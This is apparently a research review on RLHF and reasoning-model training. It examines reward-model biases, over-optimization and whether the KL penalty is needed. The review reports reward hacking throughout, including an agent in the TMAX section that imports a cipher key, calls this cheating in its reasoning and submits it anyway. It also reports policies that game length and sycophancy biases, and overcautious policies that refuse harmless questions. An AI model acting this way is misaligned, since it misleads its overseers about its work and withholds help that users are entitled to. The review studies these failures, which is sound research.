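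Formatting and stock phrases can also raise scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, bold text and the exclamation mark in openings such as "Sure!" among the features that can affect scores regardless of helpfulness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds bullet lists, even where prose would suit the question better, and suggests that many of the responses annotators preferred happened to contain them. In September 2026, *BiasReducer* was still testing corrections for length, formatting and sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the facts).

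The biases extend to tone. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, five reward models became 22.6% less accurate on average at ranking them above wrong ones. When users suggested wrong answers to questions the models could otherwise get right, the models gave those answers the top score 24% to 63% of the time.

A policy that follows these biases still writes in human language. It will produce long, confident, agreeable answers full of bold headings, a style that people can read easily but seldom use themselves. Of the four properties, fluency and legibility are mostly preserved, but behaviour gets worse. The learned reward can therefore keep a policy's output in readable English while still moving it far from the text that the pretrained model would have produced.

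### Mixed languages

Switching between languages is harder for a learned reward to catch, because each fragment may be good text on its own. *Nemotron-Cascade* describes the scores from its 72-billion-parameter reward model as high in quality, yet it adds a separate rule against language mixing. If the prompt was entirely in English and the response contained non-English tokens, the response got the lowest score in the batch minus 10. The developers evidently didn't trust the reward model to prevent language mixing by itself, though this doesn't prove that the model favoured mixed text.

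Machine translation gives clearer evidence. *Mending the Holes* (2026) trained translation models on learned quality scores that don't depend on the output's language, so a policy could score well by translating into the wrong language. Another score, for matching words between source and translation, gave too much credit for words copied from the source, which encouraged mixed-language output. The researchers added a language detector, but it was poor at identifying mixed text, so they had to add a second detector for that.

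General-purpose AI judges have a related weakness. *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025) warns that a judge may score an English answer highly even when the question was in another language. Its evaluation, which used GPT-4o as the judge, therefore replaced the judge's score with the minimum of 1 for every answer in the wrong language. A check on fluency alone would miss this problem because the English may be flawless.

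### Does the reward follow likelihood?

If a learned reward rose steadily with a text's probability under the base model, it would work like a second KL penalty. There is little evidence that learned rewards do this, partly because studies have measured slightly different things.

Fein and colleagues ran the most careful test. They took 4,800 chat responses, scored them with five reward models and calculated how likely each response was under ten language models. For language model m, they used the log probability per byte of text, s, and subtracted the median for the other nine:

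Δs = s(model m) − median s(other models)

A response has a high Δs when model m assigns it an unusually high probability compared with its peers, so the response is roughly in that model's style. Δs correlated only weakly with reward, with an average size of 0.08 to 0.12 depending on the reward model. For individual language models, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 in size, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Squaring these correlations gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in reward rankings Δs accounts for, which is about 1% on average and 4% to 16% at the extremes.

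So reward models favour some language models' styles and penalise others. But the subtraction removes whatever the language models have in common. A response to which all ten assign very low probability can have a Δs of zero, so the test can't show whether reward falls as text becomes less like language in general. The responses were also ordinary chat outputs, so the test included almost none of the text for which an anchor would matter most.

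*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier work indicating that AI judges may favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. That would pull a policy towards predictable language, but human-like text isn't always predictable to a model. The same paper cites several findings that judges give lower scores to text in languages with little training data, although people write those languages as naturally as any other.

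### Repairing the reward model

The obvious fix is to add the comparisons that ordinary preference data lacks. Bukharin and colleagues took about 1,000 of their attacker's responses, paired each with an ordinary answer labeled as better, and retrained the reward model from scratch. In the simplified score above, these pairs give the loss some information about b.

After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell, though their best quality rose only slightly. The procedure used about three times as much computing as standard RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made results worse, probably because the attacker's responses were too similar. The method depends on disagreement between reward models, so it misses any bad response that all of them overrate.

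Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give each response and a paraphrase of it similar scores. This roughly halved the loss of accuracy on altered conversations, from 15.3 to 7.9 percentage points on the easy set, and also helped with changes that were nothing like paraphrases. In a judge's comparisons, answers chosen with this reward model won up to 59% of the time against those chosen with a standard one. However, a reward model trained to ignore differences in wording could also give a policy less reason to avoid odd wording, and these tests don't measure that effect.

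Stylistic biases are harder to remove one at a time. Fein and colleagues estimated the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates padded answers from short ones, and subtracted it. In the older model this cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07, with little loss of general accuracy across the models tested. The same approach failed for sycophancy, because removing agreement with wrong suggestions also removed agreement with right ones. Biases can also be linked. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding that training a policy to exploit either length or sycophancy alone also increases the other.

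Another possibility is to detect unusual text without changing the score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) builds a reward model with a compressed internal representation and measures how far each response lies from the starting model's responses in that representation. Responses that exploit the reward show up as statistical outliers. A reward model can therefore hold usable information that a text is abnormal even when the score is high. But the detector, like the KL penalty, measures distance from the starting model, though in a different space.

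Zhang and colleagues propose adding their gibberish to adversarial training, but leave testing this to future work. Bukharin and colleagues' two rounds of adversarial training fixed the weaknesses that one kind of attacker could find starting from fluent text, but the remapped search doesn't start from fluent text.

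## What happens when a policy is trained on a learned reward with little or no KL penalty?

A policy trained with little or no KL penalty usually keeps writing fluent text. Its answers tend to improve for a while and then get worse, and a weak reward model seems to make this decline start sooner. Results from several teams that removed or nearly removed the penalty look contradictory, partly because a run can fail in two ways. The policy can over-optimize, meaning the reward score keeps rising while real quality falls, or training can fail, meaning the reward falls or never rises. The KL penalty can help with both problems, but for different reasons.

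### A penalty too small to matter

The largest models in these experiments came from Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chat models of up to 52 billion parameters against learned reward models, with β = 0.001. The divergence from the starting model typically stayed below 100, so the penalty rarely subtracted more than 0.1 points from the reward. On their reward scale, people should prefer an answer that scores 0.1 points higher than another 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for equal scores. They wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

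The language remained good. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues warn that this preference may not carry over to real-world tasks.

They also found that for much of training, the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. They attribute this to the policy still making small changes. If training shifts the policy by a small amount δ, the reward changes roughly in proportion to δ, because nobody had optimised the starting model for it. The divergence changes in proportion to δ², because it has its minimum, zero, at the starting point. The reward gain is therefore proportional to √KL, and doubling the gain takes four times the divergence.

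Still, text with a divergence of 100 can be very strange. A token that the reference model gave a probability of 1 in 100 adds about 4.6, so an average answer could contain about 22 such tokens before reaching 100. The penalty was too weak to prevent such text, so either the learned reward or the combination of the starting point and small updates must have prevented it, and these runs can't show which.

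Conditions were also unusually good for the final model's learned reward, because the team collected new comparisons of its latest policies' outputs roughly every week and retrained the reward models on them. The reward models' training data therefore stayed similar to the text the policies were producing.

Bai and colleagues proposed this retraining to remedy the over-optimization they had seen with fixed reward models. To detect it, they split a fixed set of comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. When small policies trained against equally small reward models, the 52-billion-parameter reward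 model eventually rated their answers as poor. The team also stopped some runs early because they had become unstable, which happened more often with small models.

### Removing it altogether

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model without the KL penalty and saw no drop in win rate. After 100 training steps, the model beat text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in 48.2% of comparisons, versus 46.7% for the model trained with the ordinary penalty (β = 0.02). Later in training, the divergence without the penalty was about six times as large as with it, but the win rate stayed between 47% and 49%.

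Across all runs, win rates rose sharply as the policy diverged from the starting model, then gradually fell. The best results came at a divergence of about 0.05 to 0.12 per token, or 10 to 24 for a 200-token answer.

Sun and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains small matrices added to it. These matrices had about 0.2% as many parameters as the whole model. The team suspects that freezing most of the network already restrains the model, which would make the KL penalty redundant, but they didn't have the hardware to check this by training the whole network.

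Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, found that the penalty helped all three sizes of their Qwen models on instructions from AlpacaFarm, the same collection that Sun and colleagues had used. They stopped each run, with or without a penalty, when its win rate was highest. This let them check whether the penalty improved performance beyond early stopping, since it might only slow the policy down. They cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) for the claim that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance, but in their own runs the penalty improved performance more than early stopping alone.

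An earlier result seems to favour the penalty even more. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, and varied only β. The average reward was −2.86 with no penalty, −2.77 at β = 0.1, −1.85 at β = 0.2 and −2.13 at β = 0.4.

| Run | Measure | Starting model | No KL penalty | With KL penalty |
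|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 7B | Win rate | 37.0% | 48.2% | 46.7% |
| Ackermann and colleagues, 0.5B | Win rate | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Same, 1.5B | Win rate | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Same, 3B | Win rate | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Mukobi and colleagues, 7B | Reward score | – | −2.86 | −1.85 (β = 0.2) |

(The two sets of win rates come from different opponents and judges, so only figures in the same row are comparable.)

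The bottom row doesn't show over-optimization, because the reward was lower without the penalty. Removing a penalty can't reduce the highest reward a policy could reach, so training must have failed to reach it. Mukobi and colleagues blame instability. When they searched for good settings, 37% of their PPO runs diverged, and only 15% ended with more reward than they started with. They also kept the other settings from their best run, which had a penalty, and those settings may not suit a run without one. A penalty can therefore be useful just because it steadies training, even when the policy isn't exploiting the reward model.

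LoRA doesn't explain the disagreement by itself. Mukobi and colleagues used it too, and their runs still did badly without a penalty.

The quality of the reward model is a more likely cause. Mukobi and colleagues' reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and agreed with human preferences only 67% of the time. Ackermann and colleagues built each reward model from the policy's own starting model, so the smallest had only half a billion parameters. Bai and colleagues found that large reward models are harder to over-optimize. Together, these results suggest that the penalty matters most when the reward model is weak. But the studies also differ in algorithm, data and length of training, and none tested reward models of different quality with and without the penalty.

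Win rates also vary a lot by chance. Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole procedure, including the fine-tuning and the reward model, three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the KL penalty, the win rates were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, a spread about twice the 6-point gap between penalty and no penalty in the table. They also put the KL estimate in the loss rather than the reward. In the loss, only the k2 estimator gives the same gradient as the standard penalty, so their "with KL" runs may have been restrained somewhat differently.

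### The same task with a true and a learned reward

Unlike these experiments, *(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares a learned reward with a perfectly accurate one on the same task, a number game. The model receives a target and a few numbers, and has to reach the target by arithmetic. Given the target 24 and the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6, it could write "4+6=10, 10-2=8, 8*3=24".

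The policy was a small network with about 124 million parameters and the same design as GPT-2, an early language model. The team trained it from scratch on arithmetic, with no ordinary text. After supervised fine-tuning, it solved 43.5% of new puzzles of the kinds it was trained on. The team then trained one policy using a rule that checked the answers and another using a reward model fitted to that rule's results, both without a KL penalty (β = 0).

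With the rule as the reward, accuracy kept rising throughout training. With the reward model, it rose for about 2,500 steps and then fell below the starting level. (The two runs also had different learning rates, so the reward wasn't quite the only difference.)

The reward model had seemed good enough at picking the best of five answers to familiar kinds of puzzle. Its choice was right 60% of the time, compared with 61.9% when the rule picked. With 20 answers and unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, the figures were 12.7% and 26.9%. The reward model was therefore a much worse judge when the search was wider and the puzzles were new, and reinforcement learning makes a wide search of this kind.

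The declining run also penalized improbable tokens. At each position, the permitted tokens were the most probable ones under the fine-tuned model that the policy started from, up to a total probability of 95%. An answer containing any other token received a reward of −40. The team invented this rule because a strong KL penalty stopped the policy from learning and a weak one let its accuracy drop. The settings for the reward-model run include the rule, so accuracy evidently fell despite it. With neither the rule nor a KL penalty, accuracy quickly fell to zero.

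Even then, the sample answers kept the right form. For one puzzle with the target 24, the policy wrote "6*3=18, 7-3=4, 18+4=22", which the reward model scored at 3.28. Correct answers scored higher in the samples the team printed. The policy had settled on wrong answers with fairly good scores, so training seems to have exploited the reward model's errors and also got stuck before reaching the higher-scoring correct answers.

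The experiment isolates the effect of a fallible reward better than any of the larger experiments, but it can't show how such a reward affects a policy's human-like language, because this policy had none to begin with.

### Fluent failures and incoherent ones

In the larger experiments, most of the failures were in fluent text. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. These responses were good English and would have suited some conversations.

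They found that the policy had been over-optimized for harmlessness. Their training prompts included ordinary requests, where the reward favoured helpfulness, and hostile ones, where it favoured harmlessness. Refusing is an easy way to score well on a hostile prompt. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. The data made this worse, because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two responses to hostile prompts, which left few examples of excellent responses to those prompts. The team partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

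Mukobi and colleagues give a more extreme example from their own method, SuperHF, which doesn't use reinforcement learning. The language model writes several answers and learns to imitate the one the reward model scores highest, with a KL term to keep it near its starting point. They asked a model trained without that term how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream. It replied that the conversation could not continue because the user's content violated community standards. It gave the same reply, or a close variant, to almost every hostile question and to some harmless ones.

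The SuperHF run without a KL term received the highest reward, but its answers became very similar to one another. With a KL coefficient of 0.35, the reward was slightly lower and the answers stayed almost as varied as the original model's. The learned reward alone therefore kept the text fluent but not relevant or varied.

The reward model in *SuperHF* also seems to have given polite text higher scores. Some models wrote extra turns of the conversation, in which an imaginary user and the assistant repeatedly thanked each other. The team removed these turns with a text filter before scoring the answers.

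Removing the KL penalty can also cause milder changes that are easy to miss. When Sun and colleagues asked their models for short biographies, removing the penalty mainly made the answers longer. The average answer was 121 tokens before reinforcement learning, 171 after training with the penalty and 218 after training without it. The share of individual facts that were correct barely changed, at 39.7%, 39.4% and 38.4% respectively.

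The failures are probably fluent because the reward model's errors closest to what the policy already writes are errors about fluent text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that surface features such as verbosity had a correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models, but −0.12 with people's choices. A policy that already writes good English can therefore earn undeserved reward by writing slightly longer or more polished English. To reach high-scoring gibberish, it would first have to pass through gibberish that scores poorly.

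The clearest example here of an incoherent failure is the surplus brackets and HTML tags that Ackermann and colleagues saw when a small language model judged arithmetic answers. That judge was a general chat model following written instructions, not a reward model trained on preferences. The KL penalty made a very large difference to the 1.5-billion-parameter policy but much less to the 0.5-billion-parameter one, whose accuracy was 24.2% with the penalty and 20.7% without it. The 20.7% figure varied by about 4 points between runs, so the smaller policy may not have benefited at all.

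*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a bug that reversed the sign of the reward in a model meant to write text with positive sentiment. Reversing the reward alone would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because the reward included the KL penalty, so the model would be rewarded for moving away from normal language. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself. The two reversals cancelled out, so the penalty still held the model near natural language while it learned to write the most negative text it could. The learned reward can't have kept this text fluent, because training pushed its score as low as possible. The penalty and the model's starting point are the remaining possible explanations.

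None of these papers reports that a policy went from producing fluent text to gibberish while training on an ordinary, preference-trained reward model with β = 0. This is weaker evidence that policies stay fluent than it may seem, because the studies measured win rates, rewards and accuracy rather than fluency, and a run that diverges may well produce garbled text that nobody prints. The answers were also often short, which left little room for the text to become incoherent. Ackermann and colleagues limited theirs to 106 tokens in the RLHF experiments, and Mukobi and colleagues limited theirs to 64 in the standard SuperHF runs.

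### Does the policy need to stay near its starting point?

A stronger KL penalty did not reliably protect InstructGPT's abilities, which suggests that drift from the starting model was not the main danger. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tasks, including SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. They raised the penalty coefficient β from its normal value of 0.02 to as much as 2, using the original GPT-3 as the reference model. The drops in task performance remained, and the largest penalties also reduced reward significantly.

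Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training worked much better. With a few examples in the prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 58.9 on SQuAD, the RLHF version scored 48.1, and the version with pretraining text scored 58.3. This is probably because the KL penalty compares the two models only on the policy's own responses to the training prompts, so it doesn't directly constrain how the policy handles kinds of passages that never appear in those prompts.

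Reference resets test the importance of the starting point more directly. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, typically resetting the reference to the current policy every 200 steps. The policy could therefore travel a long way from its original starting point, but only in stages. They compared this with a fixed reference and a carefully chosen β:

| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
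|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The percentages show how often a larger reward model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary. Resets did much better for three of the four models and about equally well for the other. Lowering β in steps during training, while keeping the original reference, worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets. On this task, at least, limiting the policy's recent movement was more useful than keeping it close to its starting model.

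On the AlpacaFarm instructions, however, resets did no better overall than the fixed penalty. With the 3-billion-parameter model, resets won 49.2% of comparisons and the fixed penalty won 52.8%. With the two smaller models, the methods were within half a point of each other. The judge in the summarisation experiment was also a learned reward model, an earlier relative of the Skywork model that rated optimised gibberish above GPT-5's answers. A policy could therefore score well by exploiting errors that the judge shared with the reward model used in training.

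Ackermann and colleagues think that resets help by steering training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to the policy's weights would greatly reduce its reward. A policy on a sharp peak writes many responses that the reward model scores very differently from nearly identical ones. People would rate such similar responses about the same, so some of the scores must be wrong. On a flat peak, similar responses get similar rewards, so such errors are less common.

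Their other method, gradient regularization, aims for flat peaks directly and needs no reference model. If J is the average reward, training maximises

J − γ‖∇J‖²

where ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the policy's weights and γ sets the strength of the restraint. To apply it, the algorithm computes the gradient as usual, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the update so that the policy heads for flatter ground. In their mathematics experiments, this added about 0.09 seconds to a step in which writing the answers took 7.4 seconds.

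With β = 0 and this restraint, the three Qwen models, from smallest to largest, won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of the AlpacaFarm comparisons. With the KL penalty, they won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. The advantage over the KL penalty was greatest when the reward model was weak. A policy can therefore do well on a learned reward without any term that refers to its starting model, as long as something else limits how far it exploits the reward model's errors.

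The theory behind this is less secure than the results. It assumes continuous actions, whereas text consists of discrete tokens, and it gives no protection against a reward model that is wrong over a wide, flat region. A reward model that favours long, flattering answers might have this kind of error, since it would score many similar answers too highly. The win rates might not reveal the error, because GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the preference data and judged the final answers.

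## Why did reasoning recipes drop the KL penalty, and who kept it?

Developers of reasoning models dropped the KL penalty mainly because they wanted the policy to move far from its starting point and expected a rule-based reward to be hard to exploit. Few of them published measurements of the effect. The available comparisons suggest that a small penalty makes training steadier but slows reward growth, and teams have weighed that tradeoff differently.

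### DAPO's argument

The best-known argument for dropping the KL penalty is a few sentences in *DAPO*, the March 2025 recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. RLHF aims to align the model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model. But a model learning to write long chains of thought "can diverge significantly from the initial model", so *DAPO* concludes that this restriction "is not necessary".

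This doesn't follow as stated, because the fact that a policy can drift is not a reason to allow it. The missing step is presumably that good long reasoning is far from what the base model writes, so the KL penalty would discourage the policy from improving.

The total KL penalty grows with the length of the response. Suppose the policy diverges from the reference model by 0.05 per token, which is at the low end of the range where Sun and colleagues' chat models did best. Over a 200-token answer the divergence is 10, and with the coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath* the penalty is 0.4 points. Over a 10,000-token chain of thought the divergence is 500 and the penalty is 20 points. DAPO's rule gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a difference of only 2 points, so a 20-point penalty would outweigh anything the policy could gain from long reasoning. With a coefficient of 0.001,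 however, the penalty for the same chain would be only 0.5 points, less than the gain from a right answer. The argument is therefore a reason to avoid a strong penalty, but it doesn't show that having no penalty is better than having a very small one.

DAPO also used a correctness rule instead of a learned reward model, because policies tend to exploit learned reward models. The reward was close to exact partly because the team picked and edited problems that a simple program could mark. For example, if an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a + b + c, so that all 17,000 training problems had whole-number answers.

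Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, the DAPO recipe reached 50% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning run on the same base model had reached 47% with twice as many training steps as DAPO.

DAPO breaks the 20-point gain down into five changes:

- ignoring answers that the length limit cut off (6 points)
- Clip-Higher, a looser upper clipping limit meant to keep the output varied (2 points)
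- a gradual penalty for overlong answers (3 points)
- giving every token equal weight in the loss, partly to discourage gibberish and repetition in very long answers (1 point)
- replacing questions on which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong (8 points)

Removing the KL penalty is not on the list. The training details describe the baseline as "naive GRPO", which normally includes the penalty, but give no value of β for it. If the baseline had no penalty, the experiments never compared training with and without it, and if it had one, the penalty was removed along with some other change, so none of the 20 points can be credited to removing it. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* nevertheless cites DAPO among the works that advocate removing the penalty to improve performance.

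### Memory, speed and exact rewards

The penalty also uses memory and computing time. Lambert shows in *Lecture 10* of his post-training course that the trainer has to store a second model and run it on everything the policy writes. For a 32-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, the extra weights take up 64 gigabytes. DAPO sampled 8,192 responses of up to 20,480 tokens each in every round, so scoring them with a second model would have taken a lot of computation too.

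Developers also dropped the penalty to speed up learning. According to Lambert, developers of reasoning models often did so to enhance learning, and the team behind GLM-5, a 2026 model, removed it "to accelerate RL improvement".

Like Liu and colleagues, Lambert points to the accuracy of the reward, arguing that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization, so the penalty now plays a smaller part.

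That argument is strong for whole-number answers to mathematics problems but weaker for agents, which act over many steps and whose work is harder to check. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal and used a test program to check whether each task had succeeded. They had a language model review about 14,600 of these tasks. It flagged 76.4% for having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9% for giving away the answer in the agent's starting files. The team then repaired most of the faulty tasks.

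A verifiable reward can still be exploited. Even after training on the repaired tasks, their 9-billion-parameter agent sometimes cheated. On one benchmark task, it was supposed to break a cipher but instead imported the secret key from the program's memory. The agent called this cheating in its chain of thought but submitted the solution anyway. The benchmark gave the solution no credit.

### Practice in 2026

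By mid-2026, setting the KL coefficient β to zero was an ordinary default in research on mathematical reasoning. For example, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses β = 0 in its experiments without defending the choice.

A policy trained without a KL penalty doesn't necessarily drift without limit. Lambert shows training curves for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained with GRPO directly from the base model, with β = 0. Over about a million sampled responses, the reward climbed while the divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert describes as healthy. Something other than a penalty was evidently limiting the drift, though the curves measure probabilities and don't show what the text looked like.

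Among larger models, Lambert reports that neither GLM-5 nor Moonshot AI's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, use a KL penalty, and that the Kimi recipes have no reference policy at all. It would be easy to get a different impression of Kimi from its mathematics. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) writes a Kimi-style loss as the average, over responses from the current policy, of

( (1/η) · log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − r(x, y) + b )²

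Here π_t is the policy at the start of the current round of training, π is the policy being updated, η sets the step size and b is a baseline for the question. The loss is zero when π(y|x) = π_t(y|x) · exp( η(r − b) ). This is the reward-tilted formula with 1/η in place of β and π_t in place of the original reference model.

A recipe with this loss would have a KL-style term but no fixed reference model, so both descriptions could be true of it. The formula alone doesn't establish what Moonshot used for K3. Lambert mentions a different method in the Kimi recipes, which discards the gradient from any token whose log ratio falls outside a set interval. That method also measures change from the policy that generated the text, so it is consistent with his statement that Kimi has no reference policy.

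Unusually, Ivison, Lambert and colleagues tried training both with and without a KL penalty. Their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward overall, so they chose β = 0. They give no figures for either effect.

Two circumstances favoured that choice. They evaluated the model every 100 steps and reported the best version, so a collapse late in training would have had little effect on the reported result. They also made the comparison in the first version of the paper, apparently before the tasks were repaired, so some of the extra reward without a penalty may have come from passing weak tests. A team that needed to train for longer, or that trusted its tests less, might have chosen differently given the same results.

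A KL penalty doesn't always stabilise training either. *ARMOR* (2026) took a run whose performance had begun to fall and resumed it from its best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with various KL coefficients. The penalty did not make training both stable and improving, and with β = 1.0 the model stopped learning. *ARMOR* attributes this to the standard divergence, which penalises a policy for writing text that is unlikely under the reference model, but not for abandoning good answers that the reference model would have given. Because the reference was the best checkpoint and not the initial model, the experiment tests whether the penalty can rescue a failing run and provides little evidence about how well it keeps text close to its original form.

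### Recipes that kept a penalty

The visual-spatial study, where β = 0.0001 was enough to prevent collapse, is still the clearest report of harm from removing the KL penalty. It trained small versions of Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images and video, to judge things such as distances and room sizes from video.

The evidence is two training curves for the format reward, which is 1 if a response puts its reasoning and its answer inside the right tags and 0 otherwise. This is slightly closer to a test of the text's form than the accuracy and preference measures used in most of the experiments discussed so far. But a policy can lose the tags and still write good English, or keep them and write nothing useful between them, as these models sometimes did. When the team added a reward for length, some responses contained extra empty tags. The best 2-billion-parameter model, whose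 average benchmark score rose from 23.3 to 35.4, was trained without a format reward on prompts that asked only for a short answer, so the curves don't show whether it needed the penalty.

Such a small coefficient may matter because it helps a policy recover, though the study didn't test this. At β = 0, a policy that fails in the same way every time gets no correction, because identical rewards produce no gradient. With any positive β, the KL term can still produce one, and since common optimisers rescale small gradients, its effect could be much larger than the coefficient suggests.

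*Explore More, Drift Less* (September 2026) keeps the penalty for a different reason. Its recipe, CANOPY, is for agents that learn by trying tasks in an interactive environment. Such environments usually offer few tasks, so the policy trains on each one many times and tends to narrow towards the kind of attempt it already makes. CANOPY penalises divergence from the base model, which stays fixed throughout training, to pull the policy back towards the base model's wider range of attempts.

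CANOPY rewards only the final outcome because its designers regard partial credit as another cause of drift. They still saw a use for the KL penalty, which this kind of reward was supposed to make unnecessary. They put the k3 estimate in the loss, so the penalty acts roughly like the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. This suits a recipe meant to preserve breadth, but it does less to prevent strange new text.

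In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training with verifiable rewards on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) warns more generally about a failure called reference drift. Between roughly steps 100 and 300, the reward keeps rising and the divergence from the reference model grows without limit, while the score on a separate test falls. This is over-optimization again, but with a reward that a program computes. To prevent it, Verma recommends a β of at least 0.001, or at least 0.005 if the reward includes partial credit for surface features such as length or keywords.

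Verma also advises against routinely refreshing the reference model, because a moving reference no longer ties the policy to the base model's abilities. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiments, however, reference resets did well. Both could be right if resets help the policy find reward safely but make it more likely to lose what the base model could already do.

The book presents reference drift as something its author has seen firsthand, but the entry names no run and gives no scores. Verma gives a more detailed account of training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to fix software bugs. With no KL penalty, the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens within roughly 30 steps. The next run didn't collapse, but Verma had added both a KL penalty and a separate control on entropy, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone. A later run with a coefficient of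 0.01 stayed stable for 146 steps but didn't learn to solve the tasks, which Verma attributes to the tasks being too hard for the model.

Verma lists one failure that the KL term itself appears to have caused. Every answer in a group kept getting the same reward, so the penalty supplied the only gradient, and the model collapsed into 256 tokens of garbage. A correctly computed penalty would pull the policy back towards the reference model's ordinary text, so the collapse is hard to explain unless the implementation was faulty.

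| Recipe | Task | Penalty for leaving the starting model | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Competition mathematics | None | Long reasoning can move far from the start |
| GLM-5, as Lambert reports | Agents | None | Faster improvement |
| Kimi K2 to K3, as Lambert reports | Agents | None | – |
| Ivison and colleagues | Terminal agents | None, after trying a small one | The penalty lowered reward |
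| *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* | Questions about video | β = 0.0001 | Training collapsed without it |
| *Explore More, Drift Less* | Interactive agents | Yes, with a fixed base model | Repeated tasks narrow the policy |
| Verma | Mathematics, search and coding | At least 0.001 advised | Reward can rise while test scores fall |

The recipes in the table don't divide neatly by reward type or task. All of them use rewards that a program can compute, yet some keep the KL penalty and others drop it. Both groups include agent recipes.

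### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

Many of the recipes that dropped the KL penalty still restrict how the policy changes. Lambert says that regularization is becoming popular again in training agents that use tools, but that it now targets a different kind of drift, the gap between the policy that generated a response and the policy being trained on it.

On-policy training has no such gap in principle, but one program usually generates text quickly while another trains the model, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. Large systems also keep generating text during training, so a response may come from a version of the policy that is several updates old. Ivison and colleagues allowed a lag of up to four steps. Their tasks often took more than 20 turns, and instability grew once the agent had taken more than 10. The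 instability didn't appear in pilot runs with fewer than five turns.

These gaps can be large. When Verma generated text with a compressed 4-bit copy of a model, 18.6% of tokens had a probability ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2, and one token's ratio was off by a factor of about 825. Training on such tokens as if the current policy had written them gives badly wrong updates.

The usual clipping rule limits the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for a token. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which Ivison and colleagues used, in effect limits the difference. It treats each step as a choice between the token that was written and all other tokens, and ignores the token if its two probabilities differ by more than a threshold, which they set to 0.1. If a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.75, the ratio is 0.83, so clipping at 0.8 wouldn't affect it, but DPPO ignores the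 token because the difference is 0.15. If another token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003, clipping stops the increase because the probability has tripled, but DPPO allows it because the difference is only 0.002.

Lambert explains that using the difference is appealing because it stays stable when probabilities are low, while ratios become extremely noisy. But it also makes the newer rule more lenient towards rare tokens, which a KL penalty towards the pretrained model would penalize most heavily.

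Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, prove that the clipping rule has the same gradient as a KL penalty whose strength varies from sample to sample and jumps at the edge of the permitted range. The two versions gave indistinguishable training curves on five simulated control tasks. The paper didn't test language models, but the proof doesn't depend on the task. Mathematically, then, a recipe with clipping and β = 0 does contain a KL penalty, but the penalty's reference point resets to each new policy.

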